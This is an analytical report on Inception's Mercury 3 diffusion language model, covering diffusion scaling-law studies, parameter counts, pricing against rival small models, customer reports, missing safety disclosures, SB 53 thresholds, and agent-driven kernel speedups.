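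Inception measures the threefold gain from Mercury 1 Mini, apparently the smaller of its two original models. In its text, the company doesn't name the benchmarks or explain how it combined them. A score on a 0-to-100 test can triple only if it starts at 33 or lower, so the gain depends partly on how low Mini started.

### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's loss falls as its developers put more resources into training. The usual form is a power law:

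*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

*L* is the average loss per token on text the model did not train on. *C* is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, and *a* and *b* are constants researchers fit to their results. Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, fitted the formula loss = 40.95 × *C*^(−0.0618) to a set of autoregressive models, where *C* is the number of operations used in training. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 at 10²⁰ operations. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 13 per cent, so halving the loss would take about 74,000 times as much compute. A small difference in loss between two kinds of model can therefore mean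 a large difference in the compute needed to train them.

To find such a law, researchers choose a compute budget and divide it in different ways between model size and training text. A model that is too small can't learn enough from the text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text. The lowest loss, which lies between these extremes, is the best achievable with that budget. The researchers repeat this for several budgets, and the lowest losses should fall on a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic scales.

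All the models need the same data and training method, so only size and amount of training vary. The evidence is strongest if researchers then use the line to predict the loss of a much larger model, train that model, and find the prediction was right.

### Why the Mercury releases don't establish one

A power law fits any two points exactly, so fitting one to Mercury 1 and Mercury 3 doesn't test whether scores follow a power law. A score that triples while the model grows 40 times gives an exponent of 0.3, and one that only doubled would have given a smaller exponent.

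Adding Mercury 2 and 2.5 would give four data points, but the four models differ in more than size. Mercury 2 introduced reasoning, and customer feedback guided the training of Mercury 2.5.

Such changes can matter a lot, as two open diffusion models show. *LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 2.5 per cent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 for LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. Its successor, LLaDA MoE, is slightly smaller at 7 billion parameters but scores 16.2 per cent. It was also trained on 21 trillion tokens, compared with LLaDA's 2.3 trillion.

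Inception may well have run controlled experiments before paying to train a model as large as Mercury 3, but it has not published any. Its releases at least suggest that diffusion models don't stop improving at a small size, because Inception would then have struggled to make one 40 times larger that was also much better.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model, such as Gemma 4, can grow much larger without using much more compute per token, because a router sends each token to only a few of the network's experts. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token.

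LLaDA MoE v2 has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters. Each of its layers has 128 experts, and the router picks eight of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token.

Mercury may have grown in the same way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Mercury 1 had 2.5 billion parameters and used them all, and that Mercury 3 has 100 billion and uses a tenth. The total would have grown 40-fold, but the active count only fourfold, from 2.5 to 10 billion.

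This is an inference, since Inception has published neither count for either model. But its phrase "total parameters" suggests a mixture of experts, because the distinction between total and active parameters matters mainly for such models. Research by Zhu and colleagues also supports the design. When they held the active computation fixed, adding more experts generally lowered the loss, and the benefit grew with the compute budget.

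Autoregressive models can grow this way too. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B has the same total and active sizes as LLaDA MoE v2. Equal speed at 40 times the size therefore does not by itself show that diffusion has an advantage.

The design suits diffusion less well in one respect, because the many tokens in a pass together use far more experts than a single token does. Mercury 3 therefore probably needed other improvements to stay as fast as Mercury 1, such as newer chips, better software or more finished tokens per pass.

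The one clue to Mercury 3's absolute size is that Inception was training a larger model than Mercury 2.5, which it believed was the largest diffusion language model ever trained. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) had already released a diffusion model with 100 billion total parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. If Inception knew of that model and was comparing total parameter counts, Mercury 2.5 has more than 100 billion parameters and Mercury 3 has even more.

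Hiner suspects that Inception is withholding the parameter count because it is small and would make the model look weaker than it is. Both inferences could be right, since Hiner is comparing the model with frontier models that have a trillion parameters.

### How much more training diffusion needs

In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) published the first scaling law for masked diffusion. They trained diffusion and autoregressive models with nearly identical networks on the same public collection of 627 billion tokens, using from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations of training compute. Loss followed a power law with about the same slope for both kinds of model, but the diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

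Because the slopes are similar, the disadvantage remains a roughly constant factor as budgets grow. Diffusion models keep improving with scale, as Inception claims, but they perform worse at each budget.

Part of the reason is that masked diffusion models have a harder task. They learn to fill in text in any order, while autoregressive models learn only one order. Diffusion models that use uniform noise must also work out which tokens are wrong. Masked models also learn less from each training pass, because the visible tokens don't count towards the loss.

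Later studies tried other kinds of diffusion. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 16-fold gap and reduced it to about 14-fold by dropping the factor 1/*t* from the training loss. That factor becomes very large when *t* is close to zero, so passages with hardly any blanks can distort training. They still included the factor when scoring the finished models.

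*Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) covers models that add noise to continuous numbers instead of replacing tokens. The best version, which fed the network's previous estimate back in as a guide, needed 20 times the compute of an autoregressive model, compared with 27 times without the guide.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published the largest study so far, with about 1,700 models. They first repeated the standard comparison and found that masked diffusion needs 17.8 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. At 10²⁰ operations, their fitted curves give a loss of 2.83 for masked diffusion, 19 per cent higher than the autoregressive model's 2.38.

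Wang and colleagues then scored the same diffusion models differently. The usual loss averages over every order in which a model could fill in the text, including many it would never use. They instead calculated the exact probability of the text when the model fills in one token at a time, always choosing the position where it is most confident. This change alone lowered the multiple to 12.8.

Training the models to write in blocks of 32 tokens lowered the multiple to 9.6. Splitting the network into an encoder, which reads the finished text, and a decoder, which fills in the current block, lowered it to 7.8. This split reduces training compute because the clean and masked copies of the text no longer both pass through the whole network. Smaller blocks reduced the multiple further, to 3.0 for blocks of four tokens.

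| Method | Study | Compute needed to match an autoregressive model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Nie and colleagues | 16 times |
| Masking, revised training loss | Sahoo and colleagues | about 14 times |
| Uniform noise | Sahoo and colleagues | about 23 times |
| Variant of masking that can store keys and values | Sahoo and colleagues | about 32 times |
| Continuous noise, best version | *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* | 20 times |
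| Masking, usual scoring | Wang and colleagues | 17.8 times |
| Masking, exact scoring | Wang and colleagues | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32, exact scoring | Wang and colleagues | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, split network, exact scoring | Wang and colleagues | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 4, split network, exact scoring | Wang and colleagues | 3.0 times |

The lowest figure is for a model that writes in blocks of four tokens. This model takes less compute to train, but it can finish at most four tokens per pass. The exact scoring also assumes one token per pass, so none of these multiples account for errors from writing several tokens at once.

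Wang and colleagues also tested their predictions at 3 × 10²⁰ operations, three times the largest budget they had used for fitting. All the losses were about 1.1 per cent higher than predicted, but the gaps between the models were almost exactly as predicted. For blocks of 16, they had predicted a difference in loss of 0.257 and measured 0.262. This is good evidence for a stable gap over the range they studied, though they trained each model only once and kept settings such as the learning rate fixed throughout.

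Their curve for plain masked diffusion is slightly steeper than the autoregressive one, with an exponent of 0.0659 against 0.0618. If both curves continued unchanged, diffusion would catch up at around 10³⁷ operations, far more than any training run has used. The team considers the exponents valid only for the range it tested.

Inception co-founder Volodymyr Kuleshov is one of the study's senior authors. The paper argues that training diffusion models from scratch is far more practical than people had assumed, which is also Inception's position. But it still found a gap in favour of autoregressive models in every version tested.

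### When a higher loss matters less

A higher loss does not always make a model less useful. Sahoo and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 2.1 trillion tokens. The autoregressive model scored highest on all six tests of common sense and reading comprehension, sometimes by a wide margin. On simple science questions, it scored 72.7 per cent and the best diffusion model scored 53.4 per cent.

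The team then trained the models further on 385,000 school mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K. The model with uniform noise scored 65.8 per cent, ahead of the autoregressive model at 62.9 and the masked model at 58.8. The lead over the autoregressive model is about 38 of 1,319 questions, so some of it may be due to chance. All the models generated one token at a time, so the test did not measure accuracy at high speed.

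In a separate experiment, Sahoo and colleagues compared the speed and quality of smaller models by generating text on an Nvidia H100 and using an older Llama model to measure how natural it was. Autoregressive models scored best only when total output was below 200 tokens per second. At higher speeds, diffusion models scored best. The extra training compute may therefore be worth the cost for a company that sells fast text generation.

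### How the kind of noise affects growth

Nie and colleagues found the constant gap in models that use masking, and they trained every model with the same learning rate and batch size. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the parameters, and the batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each update. The best values for both change with scale, so fixed values could distort the curve.

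To avoid this, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) tuned both settings in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*. They did 510 training runs with masking, uniform noise and three mixtures of the two, using models of 25 to 570 million parameters. Loss was 3.2 per cent higher with uniform noise than with masking at 10¹⁸ operations, but it fell slightly faster as compute grew, and the gap was 1.7 per cent at 10²¹.

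The team then used its curves to predict the losses of much larger models. It trained a masked and a uniform model with 3 billion parameters each, and a uniform model with 10 billion parameters using 10²² operations. Their losses were close to the predictions, even at 50 times the compute of the runs used to fit the curves. A scaling law needs this kind of evidence, which here extends to more compute than the study by Wang and colleagues.

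Von Rütte and colleagues also conclude that diffusion can match autoregressive models at large scale and might eventually overtake them. Their evidence is weaker because they compared their results with a trend published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used different data, instead of training autoregressive models under the same conditions. They warn that their loss figures are not directly comparable with those of autoregressive models.

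Their results also suggest that diffusion models should divide extra compute differently from autoregressive models. With ten times the compute, the best uniform diffusion model does 3.9 times as much computation per token and trains on 2.6 times as much text. Under a well-known scaling law for autoregressive models, the two increases are almost equal, at 3.1 and 3.2 times. Uniform diffusion models would therefore need less additional text as they grow, which is an advantage if good training text is running short.

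### When training data is scarce

The compute comparisons above assume plenty of fresh text. Two teams, led by Mihir Prabhudesai and Jinjie Ni, instead studied models trained repeatedly on the same limited text. Both found that masked diffusion eventually overtakes autoregressive training, according to Wang and colleagues.

A likely explanation is that masking changes the prediction task when a sentence is repeated in training. With the eight-token sentence "She sells fresh bread at the market.", an autoregressive model is trained on the same eight predictions every time. A masked model can be trained on the sentence with any of 255 combinations of tokens hidden, so it learns from the sentence more slowly but keeps learning over more repetitions.

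Repeating the same text encourages an autoregressive model to memorise it, but developers can discourage this, for example by randomly hiding parts of the input. If these methods helped enough, the advantage would come from varying the exercises rather than from diffusion itself. A fair comparison would therefore give the autoregressive model the best available protection against memorising.

The autoregressive model is ahead until the crossover, so the result favours diffusion only for developers who have more compute than they can use on new text. This could become common, since compute is growing faster than the supply of good text, as von Rütte and colleagues point out. But Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, so for now large developers can still do a lot of training before they need to repeat their data many times.

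### From 8 billion to 100 billion parameters

The scaling studies use small models, most of them far too weak to be useful products. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, was an early test of whether a masked diffusion model trained from scratch would work at a practical size. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls LLaDA's performance competitive with that of Meta's Llama 3.

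LLaDA MoE v2, released in August 2026, is a larger test. Zhu and colleagues first worked out scaling laws for mixture-of-experts diffusion models, then used them to design the model and trained it from scratch. They compare it with Qwen3, an autoregressive model with the same number of total and active parameters. The scores below are percentages from before the models were trained to follow instructions.

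| | LLaDA | LLaDA MoE | LLaDA MoE v2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Diffusion | Diffusion | Diffusion | Autoregressive |
| Total parameters (billions) | 8 | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 2.3 | 21 | 23.5 | 36 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 | 64.6 | 78.0 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 | 66.4 | 83.9 | 91.8 |
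| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 2.5 | 16.2 | 31.9 | 49.2 |
| Average of 15 benchmarks | 40.3 | 44.0 | 58.6 | 64.4 |

LLaDA MoE v2 is much better than the earlier diffusion models but trails Qwen3 on 14 of the 15 benchmarks. The difference is small on some, such as HumanEval, where LLaDA MoE v2 scores 50.0 and Qwen3 scores 52.4. Qwen3 was trained on different data and about 1.5 times as much text, so the gap may have causes other than diffusion.

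The result also suggests that the 16-fold figure overstates the handicap for models like these. If that figure applied, LLaDA MoE v2 would perform like an autoregressive model of the same size trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens, a sixteenth of its actual training data. Such a model would probably trail Qwen3 by much more than LLaDA MoE v2 does. However, both models trained on so much text that more would bring only small gains, which narrows the gap between them. Good data could also have helped LLaDA MoE v2.

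The largest open diffusion models avoided most of this computation. Bie and colleagues made LLaDA2.0, in sizes of 16 and 100 billion total parameters, by converting finished autoregressive models. They treated an autoregressive model as a diffusion model with one-token blocks, then enlarged the blocks in stages to 4, 32, 64 and 4,096 tokens. After long training at the largest block size, they reduced the blocks to about 32 tokens so that the model could write quickly and reuse earlier calculations.

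Converting an autoregressive model into a diffusion model can take relatively little training. SDAR, another diffusion model, started from Qwen3 and needed 1.05 trillion further tokens, about 3 per cent of what Qwen3 had already been trained on. But a converted model gets much of its knowledge from the autoregressive training. LLaDA2.0, which was also converted, therefore shows that a diffusion model can work at 100 billion parameters, but not how much training it would take to build one from scratch.

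Google's work has the same limitation. Its first diffusion language model, Gemini Diffusion, came out in 2025 with a reported fivefold gain in speed, according to *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*. In Google's own tests, DiffusionGemma, a conversion of Gemma 4, nearly matched the original on school mathematics but fell well behind on competition mathematics. Google gave up some quality for speed even though it had the original model, a large budget and long experience with both methods.

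Inception did not say in its announcement whether it trained Mercury 3 from scratch. If it converted an autoregressive model, some of the improvement since Mercury 1 would come from autoregressive scaling, and comparing the two models would reveal even less about diffusion.

### What could limit further growth

Bie and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that diffusion models trained from scratch still lagged behind the best autoregressive ones. They blamed mainly less training data and less mature software and hardware support. On this view, diffusion has no inherent performance limit, and its models should catch up as developers invest more in them.

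Ermon also sees further growth as an engineering problem. In September, he wrote on Inception's blog that the company's next model would require progress in training, inference, evaluation and infrastructure. In his conversation with TWIML AI, he also discussed open research problems in training diffusion models and whether they can rival or surpass autoregressive models at scale.

*Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a broad account of the field published in July, is more cautious. It describes the scaling of diffusion models as far less understood than that of autoregressive models, and says the central open question is whether diffusion follows comparable scaling laws when data is plentiful. Inception says that it does. The study by Wang and colleagues, published three months later, supports this claim up to 3 × 10²⁰ training operations, but Zhu and colleagues' formula implies that LLaDA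 MoE v2 took more than 1,000 times as many to train.

Researchers also disagree about how to divide a larger training budget between model size and training text. For masked diffusion, von Rütte and colleagues favour increasing model size more than text, while Zhu and colleagues slightly favour text. The difference may come from the mixture-of-experts design of Zhu and colleagues' models, or from the data and settings. A developer who followed the wrong rule through several large budget increases would end up with a model too big or too small for its training data.

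A developer can improve a diffusion model's answers by training a larger network or by letting a smaller one take more passes. Ordinary scaling laws leave out the number of passes, and no one has established the best balance between the two. *Discrete Diffusion Models* recommends that developers report the number of passes, response time, hardware, batch size and prompt length along with their scores. Without these details, readers may credit a larger model's size for an improvement that came from taking more passes over each answer.

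## What does Mercury 3 cost, and what is it used for?

Inception charges for Mercury 3 by the token, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their models. Input, the text a customer sends, costs less than output, the text the model writes. Reasoning tokens normally count as output, even if the customer never sees them.

Mercury 3's standard price is $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens. Inception halved both for the launch, to $0.10 and $0.35. Input costs 90 per cent less if it is cached, meaning that the service has recently processed and kept it, such as the earlier part of a conversation. Developers can try the API with 100 million free tokens, worth $10 to $35 at the launch price.

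It is unclear whether the launch price still applied in December 2026. Inception set no end date for it, and Ermon told Hiner on launch day that the company might be able to make it permanent within weeks. Inception does not seem to have announced a permanent cut or a return to the standard price since then. Artificial Analysis, which also tracks model prices, listed no price for Mercury 3 in early December.

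### How the price compares

Both rivals cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, according to press reports. The companies' price lists, Anthropic's *Pricing* from mid-November and OpenAI's *Flagship models* from mid-October, confirm these prices for ordinary prompts. The 21 November version of *Flagship models* lists an unchanged price for Luna on Flex, a half-price service for less urgent work, so Luna's standard price has probably not changed either.

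| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3, launch price | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.35 |
| Mercury 3, standard price | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna, long prompts (October) | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 |

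Suppose a customer sends 10,000 tokens, about 7,500 words, and gets 1,000 tokens back. At the launch price, Mercury 3 would cost $0.001 for the input and $0.00035 for the output, or $0.00135 in total. Either rival would cost $0.0015. At its standard price, Mercury 3 would cost $0.0027.

Mercury 3 is therefore 10 per cent cheaper than its rivals with the discount and 80 per cent more expensive without it. Every request of ordinary length costs more on Mercury 3 without the discount, because both of its standard rates are above the rivals'. Even with the discount, a customer saves at most 30 per cent, on a request that is nearly all output. Hiner puts the saving on output at 35 per cent, but Mercury 3's discounted rate of $0.35 is 30 per cent less than the rivals' $0.50.

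The next table gives the cost of a thousand requests of different kinds, each with a 1,000-token answer. It leaves out the small fee both rivals charge for storing text in the cache.

| Input per request | Mercury 3, launch | Mercury 3, standard | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens, all new | $1.35 | $2.70 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them cached | $0.54 | $1.08 | $0.69 | $0.69 |
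| 150,000 tokens, all new | $15.35 | $30.70 | $15.50 | $77.50 |

At its standard price, Mercury 3 is clearly cheaper than a rival only for long prompts. Anthropic charges five times as much for a Haiku request once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that limit. An agent that keeps a long history of its work would therefore incur the higher rate on every later step. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) reports that Luna's price rises only at 272,000 tokens. Beyond that point, Luna costs about as much as Mercury 3 at the standard price. Few prompts are this long. Anthropic says that about 90 per cent of requests to the previous Haiku had prompts of 100,000 tokens or fewer (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5*).

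Mercury 3's standard price would have been low a few months earlier. In July, OpenAI cut the price of the previous Luna by roughly 80 per cent, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). After that cut, the 10,000-token request cost $0.0032 on Luna, still more than Mercury 3's standard price. GPT-6 Luna halved that cost in September. Haiku's price fell even faster, from $0.015 to $0.0015 for the same request, when Anthropic released version 5.5 on 7 October, twelve days before Mercury 3 came out.

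Inception's own prices have changed much less. Artificial Analysis calculates a blended price, which assumes that 70 per cent of tokens are cached input, 20 per cent new input and 10 per cent output. It was $0.14 per million tokens for Mercury 2 and $0.13 for Mercury 2.5. The same mix gives about $0.12 for Mercury 3 at the standard price, $0.06 at the launch price and $0.08 for the two rivals on short prompts.

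### Why cost per task can differ

A customer pays by the token but wants a finished job, such as a corrected program or a resolved complaint. If the software can recognise failures and try again, the average cost is roughly:

cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

At the standard price, one attempt at the 10,000-token request costs $0.0027 with Mercury 3 and $0.0015 with a rival, so Mercury 3 would have to succeed 1.8 times as often to cost the same per success. For example, both would cost $0.003 per success if Mercury 3 succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the rival 50 per cent. The mixed benchmark results give little reason to expect such a large difference in general, though it could happen on particular jobs.

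The number of tokens a model uses per attempt can matter far more than the price per token. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, at several levels of reasoning. The lowest level cost 0.09 cents and took 7 seconds. The highest cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much, and took just over five minutes to write 67,647 tokens. Writing that many tokens with Mercury 3 would cost 2.4 cents at the launch price or 4.7 cents at the standard price, and would take about a minute at the advertised speed.

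Models also split text into tokens differently. Willison found that Haiku 5.5 turns the same prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5 did, so a 90 per cent cut in the price per token lowers the price of processing the same text by about 87.5 per cent. If Haiku 5.5 also needed 25 per cent more tokens than Mercury 3, the example request would cost about $0.0019 on Haiku 5.5, still well below Mercury 3's standard price.

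In September, Inception advertised "up to 70% lower cost per task" for Mercury. That figure is a best case, and it predates both Mercury 3 and Haiku's price cut. Artificial Analysis publishes the cost per task for many models, which would allow a fair comparison, but it has no figure for Mercury 3.

Tokens also often cost much less than the time someone spends waiting for them. In the earlier example of an agent writing 2,000 tokens per step, Mercury 3 saves 13.5 seconds per step compared with Luna. If an employee who costs $30 an hour is waiting, that time is worth about 11 cents, many times the price of the tokens. If nobody is waiting, the customer may as well choose the cheaper model.

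### What the first customers report

Inception said in September that thousands of developers had built with Mercury 2 and that dozens of large companies had put it into regular use, mainly for search, voice and coding. The Mercury 3 launch announcement includes statements from four companies with early access. Inception chose which statements to publish, so they are examples of what the model can do for satisfied customers and can't be used to judge how common satisfaction is.

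TinyFish AI, which builds agents that carry out tasks on websites, gives the most detail. It ran Mercury 3 in its production software on 50 navigation tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of everyday tasks on real websites. Mercury 3 worked on the live sites and completed half of the tasks. Because the sample was so small, the success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent.

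TinyFish says this was "significantly more" than GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced OpenAI model, but does not give Sol's score. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap only if Sol completed 15 tasks or fewer. Both models probably tried the same tasks, in which case a smaller gap could also be unlikely to arise by chance.

TinyFish adds that Mercury 3 used as many tokens and steps as an unnamed "frontier model". If that model was Sol, Mercury 3 would have cost less than a tenth as much even at the standard price, since OpenAI charges $2 for input and $10 for output. This makes a stronger case that Mercury 3 saves money than the comparison with Luna and Haiku does. But an agent that fails half its tasks still needs a person or another program to catch the failures.

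In Octen AI's tests for smart glasses, the median response took 2.2 seconds. The search took about 80 milliseconds and Mercury 3's generation took a median of 0.9 seconds, leaving about 1.2 seconds that Octen does not break down. Octen's founder considers a five-second answer broken. If Mercury 3 spent all of its generation time writing at the advertised speed, Haiku would need about 4 seconds to write the same text, and the whole response would take more than five.

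Octen also says Mercury 3 had the best balance of speed and quality among the fast models it tested. It does not name the other models or give a measure of quality, so only the timings are informative.

The other two accounts contain little that an outsider could check. RevisionDojo, a tutoring service, uses Mercury 3 for hints, marked answers and definitions, which now reach students in about a second. It says the quality matches or exceeds that of its previous models, which it doesn't name. Lorikeet makes voice, chat and email customer support agents for regulated businesses. It reports, without giving figures, that in early tests Mercury 3 responded faster than other models and scored higher, both on Lorikeet's own evaluations and with real customers.

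### Which work gains from speed

Voice agents need to start answering quickly. People talk at around 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens per second, so any of these models can keep up once it starts answering, but the caller notices the silence before that. Writing 300 reasoning tokens first takes 0.3 seconds at Mercury 3's advertised speed, 1.3 seconds at Haiku's and 2.3 seconds at Luna's. Inception designed Mercury Voice, introduced on 29 September, to keep this silence short. Audivi AI, Altur and OpenCall already use it for their voice agents.

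Search benefits from speed because the model may have to read and compare dozens of documents while the user waits. Agents benefit because each step can't start until the previous one finishes, although time spent on websites and other tools reduces the gain. Constantin also counts coding tools among the main beneficiaries, since they send a model one request after another.

Speed is less useful for text that a person reads as it appears. Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through between five and six tokens per second, and Luna already generates text more than 20 times as fast. Speed is also of little use when one difficult answer has to be right, as in a legal opinion or a proof, because a mistake would be worse than a delay.

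Mercury 3 is least suited to work that can wait. Anthropic takes 50 per cent off batches of requests that do not need an immediate reply, which brings the example request down to $0.00075 on Haiku. OpenAI takes 30 per cent off Luna for background requests finished within two hours and 40 per cent off for those finished within eight. Inception's announcement mentions no discount for delayed work, so a company summarising a million old documents overnight could pay 3.6 times as much for Mercury 3 at the standard price as for Haiku at the batch price.

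Mercury Decide, Inception's model for sorting large volumes of material, competes in this market. Inception says it outperforms Jev, apparently a rival model, on tests including JevBench and LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, but does not give the scores in its text. When a sorting model's answer is a single label, writing many tokens at once saves little time unless the model reasons first. Decide makes the most sense where sorting is urgent, such as in blocking a fraudulent payment or routing a call.

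### A niche or a general alternative?

Hiner leaves open whether diffusion models will remain a specialty for real-time applications or challenge the strongest models in the long term. Current prices offer some support for the first possibility. Anthropic charges $8 for input and $40 for output on Claude Fable 5.2, 80 times as much as for Haiku 5.5. It can charge that much because better answers are worth the price for some work, and Mercury 3 is far less capable than Fable. Mercury 3 competes with small models, whose prices have fallen so quickly that it needs a discount to undercut them. Its remaining advantage is speed, which only some customers need.

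The larger companies also sell faster access to their more capable models, but at much higher prices than Mercury 3. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI's "Ultrafast" service for its two GPT-6.2 models costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. Per output token, GPT-6.2 Sol on Ultrafast costs about 43 times as much as Mercury 3 at its standard price, Fable 5.2 in fast mode about 114 times, and GPT-6.2 Astra on Ultrafast about 171 times.

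These services also support the opposite view, because they suggest that customers want speed from the most capable models too and will pay heavily for it. A similarly capable diffusion model that was several times faster would have a large market. Faster generation also becomes more valuable as models reason for longer. Hiner points out that making models more intelligent usually means more reasoning and more steps, which raise both cost and response time.

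Speed can also improve answers, since a fast model has time for several attempts. If each attempt at a task has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. Benefiting from this requires a reliable way to pick out the good attempt, such as a program's automatic tests, and attempts that fail for different reasons. A few more tries would hardly help with a task that a model almost never gets right, and Mercury 3 scored only 0.17 per cent on ARC Prize's games.

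The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether diffusion models can match the strongest models at a reasonable training cost. Hiner thinks diffusion models could reach that level of ability within a year, and Google's work on DiffusionGemma suggests that it also takes the possibility seriously. But the evidence currently fits the niche view better, because the scaling studies still find that diffusion needs more training compute than the autoregressive method, and no diffusion model on sale comes close to Fable or GPT-6.2.

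That niche could still be large. A company could use an expensive model to plan a long task and a fast one for the hundreds of routine steps within it. Inception built its Mercury Router, which divides requests among several companies' models, for this kind of mixed use.

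## What is known about how Mercury 3 was built and checked for safety?

Inception does not seem to have published a system card for Mercury 3. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major model to describe their tests for dangerous abilities, their safeguards and the model's known faults. The text of Inception's launch announcement covers benchmarks, speed, prices and customers, but not safety testing.

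### What Inception has and hasn't published

| Item | Public information as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | Only a ratio: more than 40 times Mercury 1 |
| Training data | None found |
| Training compute | None found |
| Technical report | None found for Mercury 3; the 2025 report covers two early coding models |
| System card | None found |
| Safety test results | None found |
| Usage policy | General terms of use, in effect since September 2025 |

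Some of these documents may exist, because the available versions of several relevant Inception pages are older than Mercury 3. *Our Research*, from December 2025, lists academic papers but no safety documents. The company page, *We’re building the next generation of LLMs*, had no safety policy in July 2026. The developer documentation, *Models, Endpoints, and Pricing*, covered only prices, features and code examples in August. Inception may also give business customers more information privately, since it offers to help them design their own evaluations.

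Inception's *Terms of Use* (2025) prohibits political campaign content, misinformation, the promotion of extremism, breaches of computer security and "high-stakes decision making involving individual rights". It does not define that last phrase, which could cover decisions about loans, jobs or benefits. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons, although a general ban on dangerous and illegal uses would cover them.

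Inception may train its models on what users send unless they turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. It provides the model's output without warranty and limits its liability to $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

The terms also restrict customers to "internal, personal use", which doesn't fit a company like Lorikeet that answers questions from other businesses' customers. Such companies presumably have separate contracts, so the rules for much of Mercury 3's commercial use may not be public.

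### Whether the law requires more

Inception is based in California, where a law on advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish basic information about each new such model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

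Mercury 3 is very probably below the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2 per cent of the threshold. To reach the threshold on the same amount of text, a model would need about 560 billion active parameters.

Inception's budget also suggests that Mercury 3's training fell below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost nearly $140 million, almost three times what Inception raised in its last known funding round. SB 53 also counts the original training of any model that a developer modifies, so the total would be higher if Inception converted another company's model. But converting Qwen3 30B-A3B, for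 example, would add less than 1 per cent of the threshold.

Inception's revenue is not public, but it is unlikely to be above $500 million a year because the reported price for the whole company is only a little more than that. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold, so Inception would probably fall outside it too.

A sale to Nvidia would bring revenue far above the $500 million threshold, but Mercury 3 would still not be a frontier model under SB 53 unless its training had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

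### The agents' 16 per cent speed gain

Hiner reports that Inception used "swarms of Mercury 3 agents for recursive self improvement", and that the agents made the model 16 per cent faster on top of the staff's own improvements. A swarm is a large group of agents working in parallel. Constantin repeats the claim and attributes it to Ermon's interview with Hiner. The text of Inception's announcement doesn't mention it, and Hiner doesn't report what the agents changed.

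If the advertised speed of 1,068 tokens per second includes this gain, Mercury 3 would have run at about 921 without it, and a 2,000-token reply would take 2.2 seconds instead of 1.9.

The agents most likely worked on the software that runs the model. In 2025, Ermon described Inception's own serving program and optimised kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Writing faster kernels is a good task for agents because a computer can automatically check whether a new kernel is correct and how long it takes.

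Agents can already write kernels well. SyFI (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, won first place in one category of a kernel-writing contest with code that agents wrote using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with no human edits. PyTorch, the open-source software project, describes a similar system called KernelAgent, which measures what is slowing a kernel down, tries several fixes in parallel, and records what worked for use in the next round.

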